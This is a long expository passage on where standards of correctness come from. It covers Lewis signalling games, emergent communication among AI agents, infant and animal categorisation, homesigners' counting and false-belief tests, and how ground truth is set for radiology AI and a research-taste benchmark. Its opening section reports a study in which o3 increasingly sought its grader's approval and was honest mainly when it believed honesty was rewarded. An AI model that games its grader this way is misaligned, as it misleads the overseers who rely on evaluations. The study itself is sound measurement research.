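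A system that cannot control its grader may still learn to pursue the grader's approval. As with the mushroom inspector, good answers alone do not show whether a system is doing this. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests for it by changing what a model believes about its grader.

Researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. In the first copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and the users preferred the opposite style. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. They measured how often each copy used the first style. If the first copy used it 80 per cent of the time and the second 30 per cent, the gap in the grader's favour would be 50 percentage points. A model that followed the users instead would show a gap in the other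 direction.

Højmark and colleagues applied the test to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during training. The gaps stayed small when the documents set users against developers, or either group against an invented European regulation. To check the method, the researchers also tested a model that others had deliberately trained to exploit its grader. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

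They then tested honesty instead of coding style. In one test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but needed that tool to finish its task. What the model believed the grader rewarded affected the honesty of the late version of o3 much more than that of the early version. So such a model may score well on an honesty test only because it has inferred that the test rewards honesty.

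## Experiments with machines that build a shared language

AlphaZero and the models that voted on their own answers had no independent partner. Other researchers have put two or more machines together and let them develop shared meanings for their signals. The American philosopher David Lewis described the simplest form of this problem, the signalling game, in his book *Convention* (1969).

Suppose a sender can see whether a mushroom is edible or poisonous, and a receiver who can't see it has to eat it or leave it. The sender can whistle or clap. Both get a payoff of 1 if the receiver eats an edible mushroom or leaves a poisonous one, and 0 otherwise. If the two kinds of mushroom are equally common, then

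average payoff = ½ + ½ (p₁ − p₂)(q₁ − q₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the sender whistles at an edible mushroom and at a poisonous one, and q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities that the receiver eats after a whistle and after a clap. If a whistle means "edible" to both of them, both differences are 1 and the payoff is 1. If a clap means "edible" to both, both differences are −1 and the payoff is also 1. The payoff is ½ if the receiver ignores the signals and 0 if the two players use opposite codes.

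Nothing about mushrooms favours one code over the other, so the players' choice is a convention, meaning a regularity that agents follow because others do, when a different one would have worked as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on convention describes conventions as "up to us". For signals like these, the constitutive form of the social view looks right. Whistling at a poisonous mushroom is a misuse of the signal only because of how the receiver responds to whistles, though the mushroom is poisonous under either code.

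The receiver may not have to be somebody else. *Convention for One* (2026) describes Kate, who wakes at night and can't remember whether she has taken her pill, so she starts tipping the bottle over after she takes it. Earlier Kate is the sender and later Kate is the receiver, and she could just as well have given the bottle's two positions the opposite meanings. The philosopher Andrei Marmor had argued that people cannot have conventions with themselves because they already know what they did, but Kate doesn't know whether she took her pill.

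### Why a useful code may never appear

Agents do not always develop a shared code, even when both would benefit. If 90 per cent of mushrooms are edible, a receiver who always eats is right 90 per cent of the time without using signals. The philosopher Brian Skyrms explains in *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games* that a few newcomers who respond to signals may then do badly in a population whose signals carry no information. Evolution can leave that population without a code, and this becomes more likely as the gap between the probabilities of edible and inedible mushrooms grows.

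A shared code may also fail to emerge when signalling reduces the agents' reward. *Mind model seems necessary for the emergence of communication*, by Lőrincz, Gyenes and colleagues, studies a version in which a right guess earns 1, a wrong guess loses 1, and sending and listening each subtract from the reward. Before these deductions, the average gain from a signal is (p₁ − p₂)(q₁ − q₂). If both differences happen to start at 0.1, a signal is worth 0.01. If sending it subtracts 0.1, the sender loses 0.09 each time and learns to stay silent, although with a perfect code it would have gained 0.9 per signal.

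The agents in these simulations did much better under high costs when they knew each other's rewards and could work out their best reply. But when both tried to anticipate how the other would adapt, they succeeded only about half the time, presumably because each chose a code and expected the other to follow. If one agent kept its behaviour fixed, the other could learn from it.

### Colour categories with and without names

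Lewis's players can already tell the two kinds of mushroom apart and only need to agree on signals. *Coordinating perceptually grounded categories through language* (Steels and Belpaeme, 2005) examines how agents could come to share the categories as well. It describes simulated groups of ten agents that looked at 1,269 standard colour chips. When learning alone, an agent saw four chips at a time and had to find a category that fitted only one of them. If it couldn't, it added a category or extended an existing one. After a thousand of these games, the agents almost always succeeded.

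In another experiment, the agents also played Steels's game of naming colours and pointing to them. Success strengthened the word and the colour category it named. After a failure, the speaker pointed to the colour chip it had meant, and the hearer adjusted. The agents eventually understood each other about 90 per cent of the time.

In a third experiment, agents inherited their categories instead of learning them. The half of the agents that best told chips apart survived into the next generation, along with slightly altered copies of themselves. No agent heard any words. Steels and Belpaeme measured how much the agents' categories differed, with 0 meaning they were identical.

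| Source of the categories | Difference within a group | Difference between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Learning alone | 9.22 to 9.83 | 10.14 to 11.25 |
| Learning with names | 0.30 to 0.55 | 3.83 to 6.08 |
| Inheritance without names | 0.05 to 0.40 | 3.67 to 6.26 |

The measure also falls when agents have more categories, so the safest comparison is between the two figures in each row. Agents that named colours for each other ended up with nearly the same categories as the rest of their group, but not the same as those of other groups in the same conditions. Inherited categories followed the same pattern. Agents can therefore come to share categories through either communication or common ancestry.

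The solitary learners' categories differed from one another because many sets of categories work equally well for telling chips apart. Steels and Belpaeme also tried colours from photographs of natural and urban scenes, to see whether colours in the world favour certain categories. With one standard method of grouping colours, this roughly halved the differences between agents. The categories from natural scenes were only slightly closer to human ones than categories from random colours were, with correlations of 0.615 and 0.562.

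Harnad (2005), in *Language and the game of life*, objected that colours are atypical categories. He thinks language evolved because it let people acquire categories by instruction instead of trial and error, not so that agents looking at the same things could coin names for them. David Bimler, in another commentary on Steels and Belpaeme's article, mentions people with red-green colour blindness, who know that red and green are opposites although red and green samples look alike to them. They must have learned this from other people, and the naming game has no way to teach it because its agents only point at chips.

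### Codes invented from pictures

In the late 2010s, researchers gave similar problems to neural networks. Bogin, Geva and Berant (2018) had two agents learn from raw pixels in *Emergence of Communication in an Interactive World with Consistent Speakers*. The speaker saw a small grid of coloured blocks and a picture of the goal, such as moving two yellow blocks to the top row. The listener saw only the grid and the speaker's message, and had to carry out the whole task.

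Standard reinforcement learning failed because both agents began by acting almost at random and kept changing, so the listener rarely heard the same message for the same task. Bogin and colleagues got much better results by making the speaker more consistent from the start. As in Lőrincz and colleagues' game, agents learned a code more easily from a partner that changed little.

Agents' success at communicating still does not show what their code is about. Angeliki Lazaridou and colleagues had built a game in which a sender sees two photographs, say of a beaver and a bayonet, and sends one symbol to tell a receiver which is the target. Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, repeated it with 463 kinds of object and 100 symbols. The agents received the output of a network that people had already trained to recognise objects, rather than raw pixels, so human categories were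 available to them.

The agents made little use of those categories. Bouchacourt and Baroni measured how closely two systems agreed about which pictures were alike, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. After successful training, the sender and receiver scored 0.98 with each other but only 0.33 with the input. For example, two pictures of avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the input but −0.27 for the sender, while pictures of a cabin and a telephone had a similarity of 0.02 in the input but 0.94 for the sender.

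Bouchacourt and Baroni then replaced the pictures with random numbers. The agents still picked the target 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Lazaridou and colleagues had also designed a version in which the sender and receiver see different pictures of the same kind of object, such as two different beavers, to encourage the agents to signal the kind. Agents from that version picked the target 87 per cent of the time when given random numbers. In both versions, the sender almost always changed its symbol when the other item in a pair became the target. It was apparently comparing the two inputs on some low-level feature, much as a person might say "the darker one" without knowing what either picture showed.

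The agents were correct by their own standard, since the reward depended only on choosing the target. But the result is a problem for the view that a second agent determines what a word is about, because the agents completed Davidson's triangle and still settled on a feature that no human observer would have guessed. Verheggen could reply that this is her aspect problem, which only creatures with a concept of objectivity can solve.

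### Conventions among language models

Agents that already speak a human language can form new conventions too. Ashery and colleagues found in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) that populations of language models develop shared conventions and collective biases. In Lewis's game the two codes are equally good, so there is no reason to prefer either. But a population with a collective bias tends towards one convention even if another would work just as well.

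This is good evidence that machines can settle on a convention without anyone telling them which one to adopt, but poor evidence about where concepts come from, since these models too had learned from human text.

### Two views of one object

In Lewis's game the receiver knows only what the sender signals, but in most conversations both people can look at the thing they are discussing, and each may notice something the other misses. Tadahiro Taniguchi, a Japanese roboticist, and his colleagues have based a theory of language on this. Predictive coding is the idea that a brain forms its picture of the world by trying to predict what it will sense. According to Taniguchi's theory, collective predictive coding, a group of speakers does something similar together, and its words are the part of the picture that everyone shares.

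The theory grew out of a game that *Emergent Communication through Metropolis-Hastings Naming Game with Deep Generative Models* (2022) describes. Two agents look at the same object. The speaker chooses a name at random, with the probabilities that its own perception gives to each name. The listener then replaces its current name w with the speaker's name w* with probability

min(1, P(z | w*) / P(z | w))

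Here z is what the listener perceives, and P(z | w) is the probability of that perception if w is the right name. The listener always accepts a new name that fits its own perception at least as well as the old name does, and sometimes accepts one that fits less well.

Suppose two robots see an object from opposite sides and can call it "cup" or "bowl", which are equally likely beforehand. What the speaker sees has probability 0.8 if the object is a cup and 0.2 if it is a bowl. For what the listener sees, the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.6. The speaker will say "cup" 80 per cent of the time. A listener whose current name is "bowl" will accept "cup" with probability 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, and one whose current name is "cup" will always accept "bowl". So in each round the listener changes

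from "bowl" to "cup" with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

from "cup" to "bowl" with probability 0.2 × 1 = 0.2

Over many rounds, it will hold the name "cup" twice as often as "bowl", or two thirds of the time. An observer who had both views would give "cup" the same probability:

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.24 / 0.36 = 2/3

The robots reach this answer even though neither has access to what the other sees. *On Parallelism in Music and Language* (2025) calls the game mathematically equivalent to a system that "combines the brains" of the agents.

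For this to work, both agents must attend to the same object, the speaker must choose names according to what it really believes, and the listener must follow the rule. The two views must also be independent once the right name is known, or the pair will count some of the evidence twice. In practice the agents learn their categories while they play, so the group only approximates the joint inference. The first results covered two agents, and *Recursive Metropolis-Hastings Naming Game* (2023) extended the approximation to three or more. *From joint attention to shared symbols* (2026) reports simulations from November 2026 in which agents playing the game recovered the right categories better, and agreed more on words, than agents in the comparison conditions.

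Taniguchi's theory clearly explains how communication can improve what agents know, which supports the causal claim. It offers less support for the constitutive claim, because the listener tests every name against its own perception, and a single robot that walked around the object could combine the two views by itself. The group can also be wrong. If the object is a bowl, both robots will usually call it a cup, despite reasoning correctly from misleading evidence.

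### An agent that checks its own message

In all these games the signals are about things outside the agents. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) studied signals about the sender. It used pairs of small networks that started with no language, because a language model could have picked up the word "I" from human text. In each ten-step episode, each agent had a private state of 0, 1 or 2, which it saw only at the first step. At every step it had to choose one action that depended on its own state and another that depended on its partner's. It could also send one of seven tokens, including one for silence.

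With messages, the agents chose the right action for their partner's state 91 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent without them. Each of the ten pairs invented a different code. When Wu and Xiao combined agents from different pairs, the messages barely helped on average and made performance worse in 51 of 90 combinations, as expected in Lewis's game when players' codes conflict.

The tokens were self-referring in the sense that each carried information about the agent that sent it, which Wu and Xiao expected because the task required it. They were more interested in the effect of also giving each agent an echo of its own last message, which they replaced with a random token a quarter of the time. When they forced the echo to differ from what the agent had chosen to send, the agent became 23 percentage points more likely to speak at the next step, and its next message usually helped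 its partner.

To test whether the agents were just reacting to an extra stream of tokens, Wu and Xiao trained other pairs with a yoked control, in which the feedback line carried the agent's own token from a different episode. These tokens were as frequent and varied as before but unrelated to the current message. The agents communicated about as well as the others, but a forced mismatch raised their probability of speaking by only 0.0000017, compared with 0.2306 for agents with a true echo. In another condition, both agents' tokens came back in random order without labels. The agents still responded much more strongly to a change in their own token than to a change in their partner's.

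Wu and Xiao do not claim that the agents are conscious. They compare the agents with a thermostat, which also corrects errors but relies on a target that somebody set. The agents' target is the message they meant to send, in a code that nobody gave them, although the researchers supplied the echo and the reward.

So an agent can have a standard for its own signals and notice a failure before its partner responds. But this standard only catches errors in transmission. An agent that had learned the wrong token for one of its states would send that token, get the same token back and find nothing wrong. It could discover the mistake only from its partner's actions and the reward that follows.

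### A code that only two machines know

*The Efficiency Attenuation Phenomenon* (Zhang, 2026) makes a more ambitious philosophical claim, based on a game in which two agents start in corners of a five-by-five grid and have to stand on a treasure at the same time. Each agent sees its own position and the treasure but not its partner, and sends one of four symbols at each step. Some pairs learned their own code, while others used a fixed one in which the symbol showed the treasure's direction from the sender. Late in training, the pairs that learned their own code took 28.7 steps on average, compared with 43.2 for those using the fixed code.

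Zhang calls the loss of efficiency under the imposed code the efficiency attenuation phenomenon. He takes it as evidence against the philosopher Jerry Fodor's hypothesis that thinking uses an inner language, arguing that the agents' own processing does not fit a symbolic code.

The experiment is too weak to support this. No square is more than eight moves from a corner, so two agents that ignored each other's symbols, walked to the treasure and waited would finish in about eight steps. Both groups took much longer, so one may just have been learning faster than the other. Zhang does not report how pairs without symbols performed. He also trained separate pairs on each code, although his thought experiment is about agents that must give up a code they already use. He reports an entropy of 2.6 bits for the learned code, but four symbols allow at most 2.

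Zhang also argues that the learned code meets Wittgenstein's demand for a public criterion of correctness, even though people can't read it. He says the partner provides the "others" and the reward shows when communication has failed. He is right that the code is not private in Wittgenstein's sense, but this has little to do with the partner. The symbols concern positions on a grid that anyone can inspect, and a classifier could already work out an agent's situation from its symbols 58 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent by chance. The code is more like a diary in cipher, which others could learn to read, than like Wittgenstein's diary, which records a sensation only the writer can know.

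The claim that the reward provides the criterion for using symbols correctly is harder to accept. Each agent can see the treasure, so a pair can succeed with meaningless symbols or fail even when both agents use their symbols correctly. The reward measures whether the agents met at the treasure, not whether either misused a symbol. If a reward from the environment were enough to provide a criterion, a solitary agent could have one too.

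Wu and Xiao's agents are a better example for Zhang's purpose. They cannot succeed without messages, and a token that is right for one partner is wrong for another, so an agent can use the code correctly or incorrectly. Baker and Hacker, who require only that others could learn a rule, could accept this as a public standard. Malcolm might answer that two networks adjusting to a reward are not yet a community with a practice of correction.

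## Evidence from infants, animals and people without a shared language

Researchers can train a network without contact with other agents, but raising a child that way would be unethical. Psychologists have instead raised young animals in controlled surroundings, tested babies who cannot yet talk, and worked with deaf adults who grew up without a conventional language. Nearly all of these studies concern how people and animals acquire an ability, so they bear on the causal claim that agents need others. A few also challenge particular arguments for the constitutive claim.

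### Kittens that walked and kittens that rode

In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in the dark except for three hours a day, when they harnessed the kittens in pairs to a lit carousel. One kitten walked and pulled the other along, so both saw much the same scenes. Held and Hein then tested the kittens on a visual cliff, which has a shallow edge on one side and an apparent drop on the other. Only the kittens that had walked distinguished the two sides.

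Only the walking kitten could connect the changes in what it saw with its own steps. The theorems about intervention also show that an agent has an advantage if it acts rather than only watches. Nobody had to teach the walking kitten what a drop was, which is consistent with the individual view.

But *Rediscovering Richard Held* (Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo, 2020) reports that the result has been hard to replicate. One later team suspected that the riding kittens had simply paid less attention. It gave some kittens toy racing cars to watch and let others drive their cart by lifting their heads to press a switch. Both groups learned to tell the depths apart without walking, while kittens with nothing to hold their attention did not.

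Held's group had also run an experiment in which each kitten used one eye while walking and the other while riding. The kittens later passed the cliff test with the eye they had used while walking and failed with the other. This shows that riding had not made them generally timid or slow, but they may still have watched less closely during the rides. *Where Is the Action in Perception?* mentions another possibility, that the riding kittens saw depth well but had not yet learned which movements to make in response.

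Bermejo and colleagues distinguish three claims about movement: that it helps an animal learn to perceive, that it is causally necessary for that learning, and that it is part of the learning itself. They think Held's follow-up studies support causal necessity, but the results from kittens that watched toy cars count against it, at least for walking. None of the experiments tested whether a kitten needs company, because Held and Hein varied how the kittens moved and gave every kitten a partner.

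### Chicks raised with one object

Chicks can walk on the day they hatch, so researchers can raise them entirely alone. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Pandey, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which Justin Wood raised 35 chicks this way. Each chick hatched in darkness and lived for two weeks in a chamber with a screen at either end. In the first week, the only object it saw was a virtual one that turned back and forth through 60 degrees. Chicks imprint on such an object, becoming attached to it as they normally would to their mother.

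In the second week, Wood showed the familiar object on one screen and an unfamiliar one on the other, from 12 ranges of viewpoints, 11 of them new. The chicks spent more time with the familiar object, even from angles where its image differed more from what they had seen before than the unfamiliar object's image did. *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition* (Wood and Wood, 2015) found that three images of an object, taken 15 degrees apart, were enough for chicks to learn to recognise it from new angles. But *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features of Objects* reports that chicks could not recognise line drawings of objects they knew.

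A chick can therefore learn to treat very different images as the same thing without ever meeting another animal. This ability resembles the perceptual constancy that Burge used in his reply to Davidson, and it is strong evidence against the causal claim for this kind of category. It is less clear whether the chicks could make mistakes. Wood scored a trial as incorrect if the chick spent more time with the unfamiliar object, but a chick that did so may just have been curious.

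Pandey, Lee and colleagues also built a virtual copy of the chamber, recorded 10,000 images in each of four versions of it, and trained neural networks on these images without labels. Across five learning methods, the networks told the two objects apart from new angles between 68.5 and 82.6 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (Pandey, 2023) reports that transformers, which have less information about space built into their design, also solved the task.

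These networks had help that the chicks did not, because the researchers added a simple classifier to get an answer out of each network and trained it on the correct labels. With such a classifier, even networks that had learned nothing from the chamber scored between 60.1 and 76.1 per cent, depending on their size. *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (2023) used reinforcement learning agents that had to move around the chamber and choose for themselves, as the chicks did. The agents developed a preference for the object they had grown up with, but most of them recognised it only from familiar angles.

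A chick's visual system has already had some training before it hatches, because waves of spontaneous activity travel across an animal's retina before it can see. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026), in *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, trained small transformers on simulated waves of this kind. The early layers became sensitive to the angles of lines, and the later layers began to group objects by shape instead of colour, much as in newborn animals. The researchers conclude that genes need not specify this organisation in detail. But the waves are not images of anything, so a visual system that adapts to them is not yet right or wrong about the world, and it has no external check until the animal starts to see.

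### Colours before words

Babies seem to sort colours months before they can name them. Skelton, Catchpole and colleagues (2017), in *Biological origins of color categorization*, familiarised babies with one hue and then showed them a new one. They inferred that babies who looked longer at the new hue treated it as different. They tested 179 babies between four and six months old, showing each baby two of 14 hues, according to Live Science's *Babies Can Sort Colors Before They Learn the Words for Them*. The babies' responses divided the hues into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. These divisions matched common distinctions in 110 languages of non-industrial societies, and the boundaries between them matched the way the eye's first signals to the brain encode colour.

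A brain-imaging study supports the same conclusion. In *Cortical Representation of Color Categories in Prelingual Infants*, Kuriki, Yang and colleagues (2016) found that parts of the brain in babies aged five to seven months responded more when a display alternated between green and blue than when it alternated between two greens that differed by the same amount.

Garside, Chang and colleagues (2024) object in *The origin of color categories* that babies of this age have already had months of exposure to a human culture, so they tested four macaque monkeys, whose colour vision is nearly the same as ours, in more than 209,000 trials. In each trial, a monkey saw a coloured disc and, after a short delay, had to look at the identical colour among four options. If an animal has a colour category, its errors should lean towards the middle of that category.

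A closer analysis showed that the two categories the monkeys seemed to share, peach and teal, came from uneven spacing in the researchers' colours. One monkey had a category for pea green that the others lacked. It also had a small lesion in its visual cortex, so the researchers showed it colours only in the unaffected part of its view. Garside and colleagues call this category "private", but it isn't private in Wittgenstein's sense, because they discovered it from the monkey's errors.

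Human adults did share categories, and Garside and colleagues suggest that language aligns people's categories, as naming did for Steels and Belpaeme's simulated agents. But monkeys and people differ in more than language. If the infants tested by Skelton and colleagues already share categories, words cannot be the only cause of agreement. The infant and monkey results may differ partly because the infants looked at new colours, while the monkeys matched remembered ones.

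The same laboratory has since tested whether colours become categories because they matter to an animal. Feibes, Loggia and colleagues (2026), in *Color categories in macaque monkeys acquired through long-term engagement*, trained two monkeys over nine years to associate colours with the shapes of 12 objects. Each monkey then showed signs of four to six colour categories, compared with two in the control animals, and the two monkeys' categories fell at somewhat different colours. The researchers could not determine how many of these categories were real and how many were due to uneven spacing.

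If the categories are real, two animals with the same training and no language still divided up colours differently. This supports the individual view of where categories come from and suggests that experience alone may not make two animals agree. But none of the colour studies provides evidence about truth. A baby who looks longer at green has made no claim about it, and the method could not show that the look was a mistake.

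### What a name adds

Once babies begin to understand words, other people can influence how they group things. Graham, Keates and colleagues (2013), in *Distinct Labels Attenuate 15-Month-Olds’ Attention to Shape in an Inductive Inference Task*, showed 36 babies an object with a property that was not obvious from its appearance, then other objects that resembled it to different degrees. When an adult called all the objects by the same noun, the babies expected the others to share the property, even if their shapes differed. Different nouns made the babies less likely to expect this, even when the shapes were similar.

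Some psychologists describe names as invitations to form categories. In several studies, babies between six and 15 months old saw a series of things from one category, such as dinosaurs. Those who heard "Look, it's a toma!" later looked longer at a fish than at another dinosaur, but those who heard "Look at this!" or a series of tones did not. However, *From perceptual to language-mediated categorization* points out that babies in other studies formed categories in silence, so it is unclear what the names contributed.

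In *Labels Direct Infants’ Attention to Commonalities during Novel Category Learning*, Althaus and Mareschal (2014) used eye tracking and found that 12-month-olds formed a category whether they heard a name or another phrase, but only those who heard a name quickly focused on the part that the objects had in common. Eight-month-olds did not benefit from either. *Categorization in infancy* describes another experiment in which babies formed the category with or without a name, but a name changed which features they learned.

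These experiments support the claim that speakers can direct a child's attention to similarities the child might have missed. They don't show that a child without names would have no categories. An adult's choice of noun also doesn't determine whether the object has the hidden property, so a baby who trusts the noun will sometimes expect the wrong thing and can discover the mistake by handling the object.

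### Nine fingers for ten sheep

Exact numbers are a better case for the social view. In *Number without a language model*, Spaepen, Coppola and colleagues studied four deaf adults in Nicaragua, aged 20 to 29, who could not hear Spanish and had never had access to a sign language. They communicated with family and friends through their own gestures, known as homesign. All four had paid jobs and could tell which of two banknotes was worth more.

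The participants watched short animated stories and retold them to a friend or relative. One of them held up nine fingers when describing a story with ten sheep. With no time limit, they always reported the number of items on a card correctly when there were one, two or three, but only 44 per cent of the time when there were more. In other tests they had to match a number of chips or knocks on the fist.

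| Group | Correct matches, one to three items | Correct matches, more than three |
|---|---|---|
| Four homesigners | 93% | 33% |
| Four hearing adults without schooling | 100% | 91% |
| Two deaf users of American Sign Language | 100% | 94% |

The comparison groups make it unlikely that deafness or lack of schooling explains the difference. The homesigners could estimate, since their answers were usually close, but they had no reliable way to get the exact number. They sometimes raised one finger for each visible object, but none of them did this for knocks, where it would have helped most.

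In another test, the experimenter put objects in a box, held up that many fingers, and then stirred the objects, took one out or doubled them. If the number had not changed, the homesigners repeated the original gesture 97 per cent of the time. If it had changed, they never repeated it, and they almost always adjusted it in the right direction.

The homesigners therefore seem to have understood that a set has an exact number, and that nine fingers would be wrong for ten sheep, even though they often could not work out the right number. A person can apparently have a standard of correctness without being able to meet it. But the homesigners may have got the idea of exact number from the people around them, who counted all the time. Spaepen and colleagues note that the Pirahã and Mundurukú, Amazonian peoples with few or no words for exact numbers, do not use their fingers to represent numbers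 at all.

The study included only four homesigners, so it cannot show what they were missing. It may have been a memorised list of number words, but Spaepen and colleagues suggest that tally marks or an abacus might also have been enough, and a solitary person could in principle invent tally marks. The study supports the causal claim that people normally need others to learn to count, but not the constitutive claim that truths about number depend on other people, because the story had ten sheep regardless of how many fingers anyone held up.

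### Knowing that someone else is wrong

Davidson held that thought requires communication because a thinker needs the idea of a false belief. Researchers in Nicaragua have tested whether people acquire that idea through language. Deaf children there began to create Nicaraguan Sign Language in the 1970s, when the first school for them opened. The first children to use it learned a rudimentary form with few signs for states of mind, such as "know" and "think", but later learners acquired a richer one.

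Pyers and Senghas (2009), in *Language promotes false-belief understanding*, gave signers a test that used very little language. In the pictures that Scientific American describes, two boys put a toy under a bed, and one moves it after the other leaves. The signer has to work out where the absent boy will look. Adults who had learned the early form of the language did poorly, despite decades of social life. Over two years, some of them began to use more signs for mental states and also improved on the test.

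Later work with homesigners found a similar gap. Gagne and Coppola (2017), in *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, report that adult homesigners could work out what another person could see and passed a test about a photograph of a scene that had since changed, but did not pass the false-belief test. Gagne, Goico and colleagues (2018), in *False belief understanding requires language experience, but its precursor abilities do not*, came to the same conclusion. These adults could understand that a picture no longer matched the world, but an out-of-date photograph differs from a false belief because it still shows correctly how things were.

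Deaf children whose hearing parents do not sign also pass such tests several years late, even when the tests need few words, according to *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning over time*. Other findings are mixed. *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills* discusses a study in which deaf young adults' sign language ability did not predict their scores on more advanced tests, though it also criticises how the study tested the participants.

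If failing the false-belief test means lacking the concept of belief, the Nicaraguan results support Davidson's claim that people get the concept of a false belief through language. But Davidson also held that a creature without the concept of belief has no beliefs. Adults who hold jobs and handle money would then have no beliefs, which is absurd. A defender of Davidson could reply that the test does not measure whether someone has the concept, and The Transmitter's *False-belief tasks are distinct from theory of mind* also warns against treating the test as equivalent to theory of mind. In that case, the results cannot support Davidson's claim about language either.

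Other apes may understand part of this without language. Townrow and Krupenye's *Reply to Royka and Santos* (2025) describes bonobos that pointed to hidden food sooner and more often when a human partner did not know where it was. Royka and Santos think the bonobos may have represented only what the partner knew, not ignorance itself. In either case, the partner could be ignorant of the food's location without having a false belief about it.

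### What children have to take on trust

*The Quantity‐Competence Presumption* gives the age of the universe, 13.8 billion years, as an example of a claim that children must accept or reject without evidence of their own. In its experiments, children preferred people who had told them something informative to people who had stated only empty truths, even when the children could not tell whether the informative claim was accurate. They did so reliably by the age of five.

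Children can reject statements that conflict with what they see, and when two people disagree they tend to trust the one who has been right before, as *The pragmatic role of trust in young children's interpretation of unfamiliar signals* notes. The children in *When children can explain why they believe a claim* could propose ways to check something an adult had told them. Those who gave more plausible reasons for their belief proposed better checks, though the researchers had not planned that comparison.

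Young children are less good at judging whether several people have independent evidence. According to *Investigating Sensitivity to Shared Information and Personal Experience in Children’s Use of Majority Information*, four- and five-year-olds gave too much weight to a majority whose members relied on the same information. They also gave more weight to their own observations than an ideal reasoner would.

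Very young children often accept false statements too. They may not understand that a statement can be false, or they may understand this but trust the speaker. *Epistemology for Beginners* favours the second explanation. If that is right, a child may have some idea of falsity well before passing a false-belief test, though every child in these studies had grown up among people who talked.

Testimony about the age of the universe only passes on a fact that somebody else had to discover from evidence. But if an adult points to an unfamiliar flower and calls it a sobralia, the child has to trust the adult to learn the word, because studying the flower would never reveal it, though she can see the flower's colour for herself. The constitutive claim is true of names, as it is of the signals in Lewis's game.

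## How ground truth is set in working AI systems

Many AI systems learn from labels that people supply, much as a child learns the word "sobralia" from an adult. But people also label things they can get wrong, such as whether a lump is cancer. Developers can check some of these labels against a biopsy, a running program or a formal proof, but for others they have only other people's opinions. When a system disagrees with its answer key, how people decide which is wrong shows what they expect the key to match.

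### Radiologists' opinions

Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021), in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, followed the radiology department of a large American hospital for 11 months while its managers, mostly practising radiologists, evaluated five AI tools. The developers had reported high accuracy for all five. The tool that judged from a hand x-ray whether a child's bones were maturing normally had scored 0.989 on a common measure, the area under the curve. A tool that separates two groups perfectly scores 1, and one that guesses scores 0.5.

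The managers then tried the tools on the hospital's own images, and all five did poorly. One manager complained that the brain tumour tool's outline included "half the scalp". To find out why, the managers asked where the ground truth had come from in both the developers' tests and their own.

| Tool | Developers' ground truth | Hospital's ground truth |
|---|---|---|
| Bone age | Average of three radiologists | Average of two radiologists |
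| Brain tumour outline | One of four experts, then a neuroradiologist's revision | One senior neuroradiologist |
| Chest x-ray triage | Four radiologists | Two radiologists' consensus |
| Mammogram | Biopsy | Mostly one radiologist |
| Breast ultrasound | Biopsy, or a diagnosis after one year | Mostly one radiologist |

For the first three tools, both columns contain only opinions. Radiologists disagree about bone age with each other, and even with their own earlier readings, and further tests can do little to settle these disagreements. One manager said of the standard they used, "is the radiologist right? We don't know!" The bone age tool may have done badly because it was poor, or because its developers' radiologists had learned a different method from the hospital's radiologists.

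Breast cancer is different because a biopsy or a long follow-up can show whether the radiologist was right. These are expensive, so the hospital relied mostly on one radiologist's reading. But according to Lebovitz and colleagues, American radiologists miss up to 12 per cent of breast cancers on the first mammogram. If a tool had found one of those cancers, the hospital's test could have counted the finding as a mistake. The managers were uncomfortable about this, and one pointed out that it takes at least a year to learn that a negative result was wrong. They treated a radiologist's opinion as evidence about the tumour, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that expert agreement makes a diagnosis correct.

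One label did depend on a decision by the managers. In the chest tool's test, they changed an enlarged heart from "abnormal" to "normal". They were entitled to decide what should count as abnormal because the tool used that label to move urgent cases up the queue. Like the Supreme Court's ruling on tomatoes, their decision changed how people handled a case but not the physical facts.

The managers eventually went ahead with the bone age, brain tumour and chest tools, although they still could not say how accurate the tools were. They thought the possible benefits outweighed the risks, and one called their existing way of measuring tumours "horrible". A later article, *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2023), distinguishes the ground truth in a tool's training data from what objective evidence has established. The hospital's managers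 had at first treated the experts' labels as established facts.

### Experts' taste in research

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research. It uses experienced researchers' preferences as the ground truth because there was no outside check. Claude Opus 4.6, a language model, wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers scoring each proposal. When one researcher preferred one of two proposals, another agreed only 53 per cent of the time, barely above the 50 per cent expected by chance.

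The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared each revised preference with those of the two researchers from the other pair, which is a stricter test than checking whether two people agree after talking to each other. Overall agreement did not improve, ending at 49 per cent. It rose only where the researcher reported strong confidence, from 59 to 68 per cent.

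For the final answer key, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers agree with this key 77 per cent of the time. The best model they tested, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 per cent of the time, and the others did about as well as chance.

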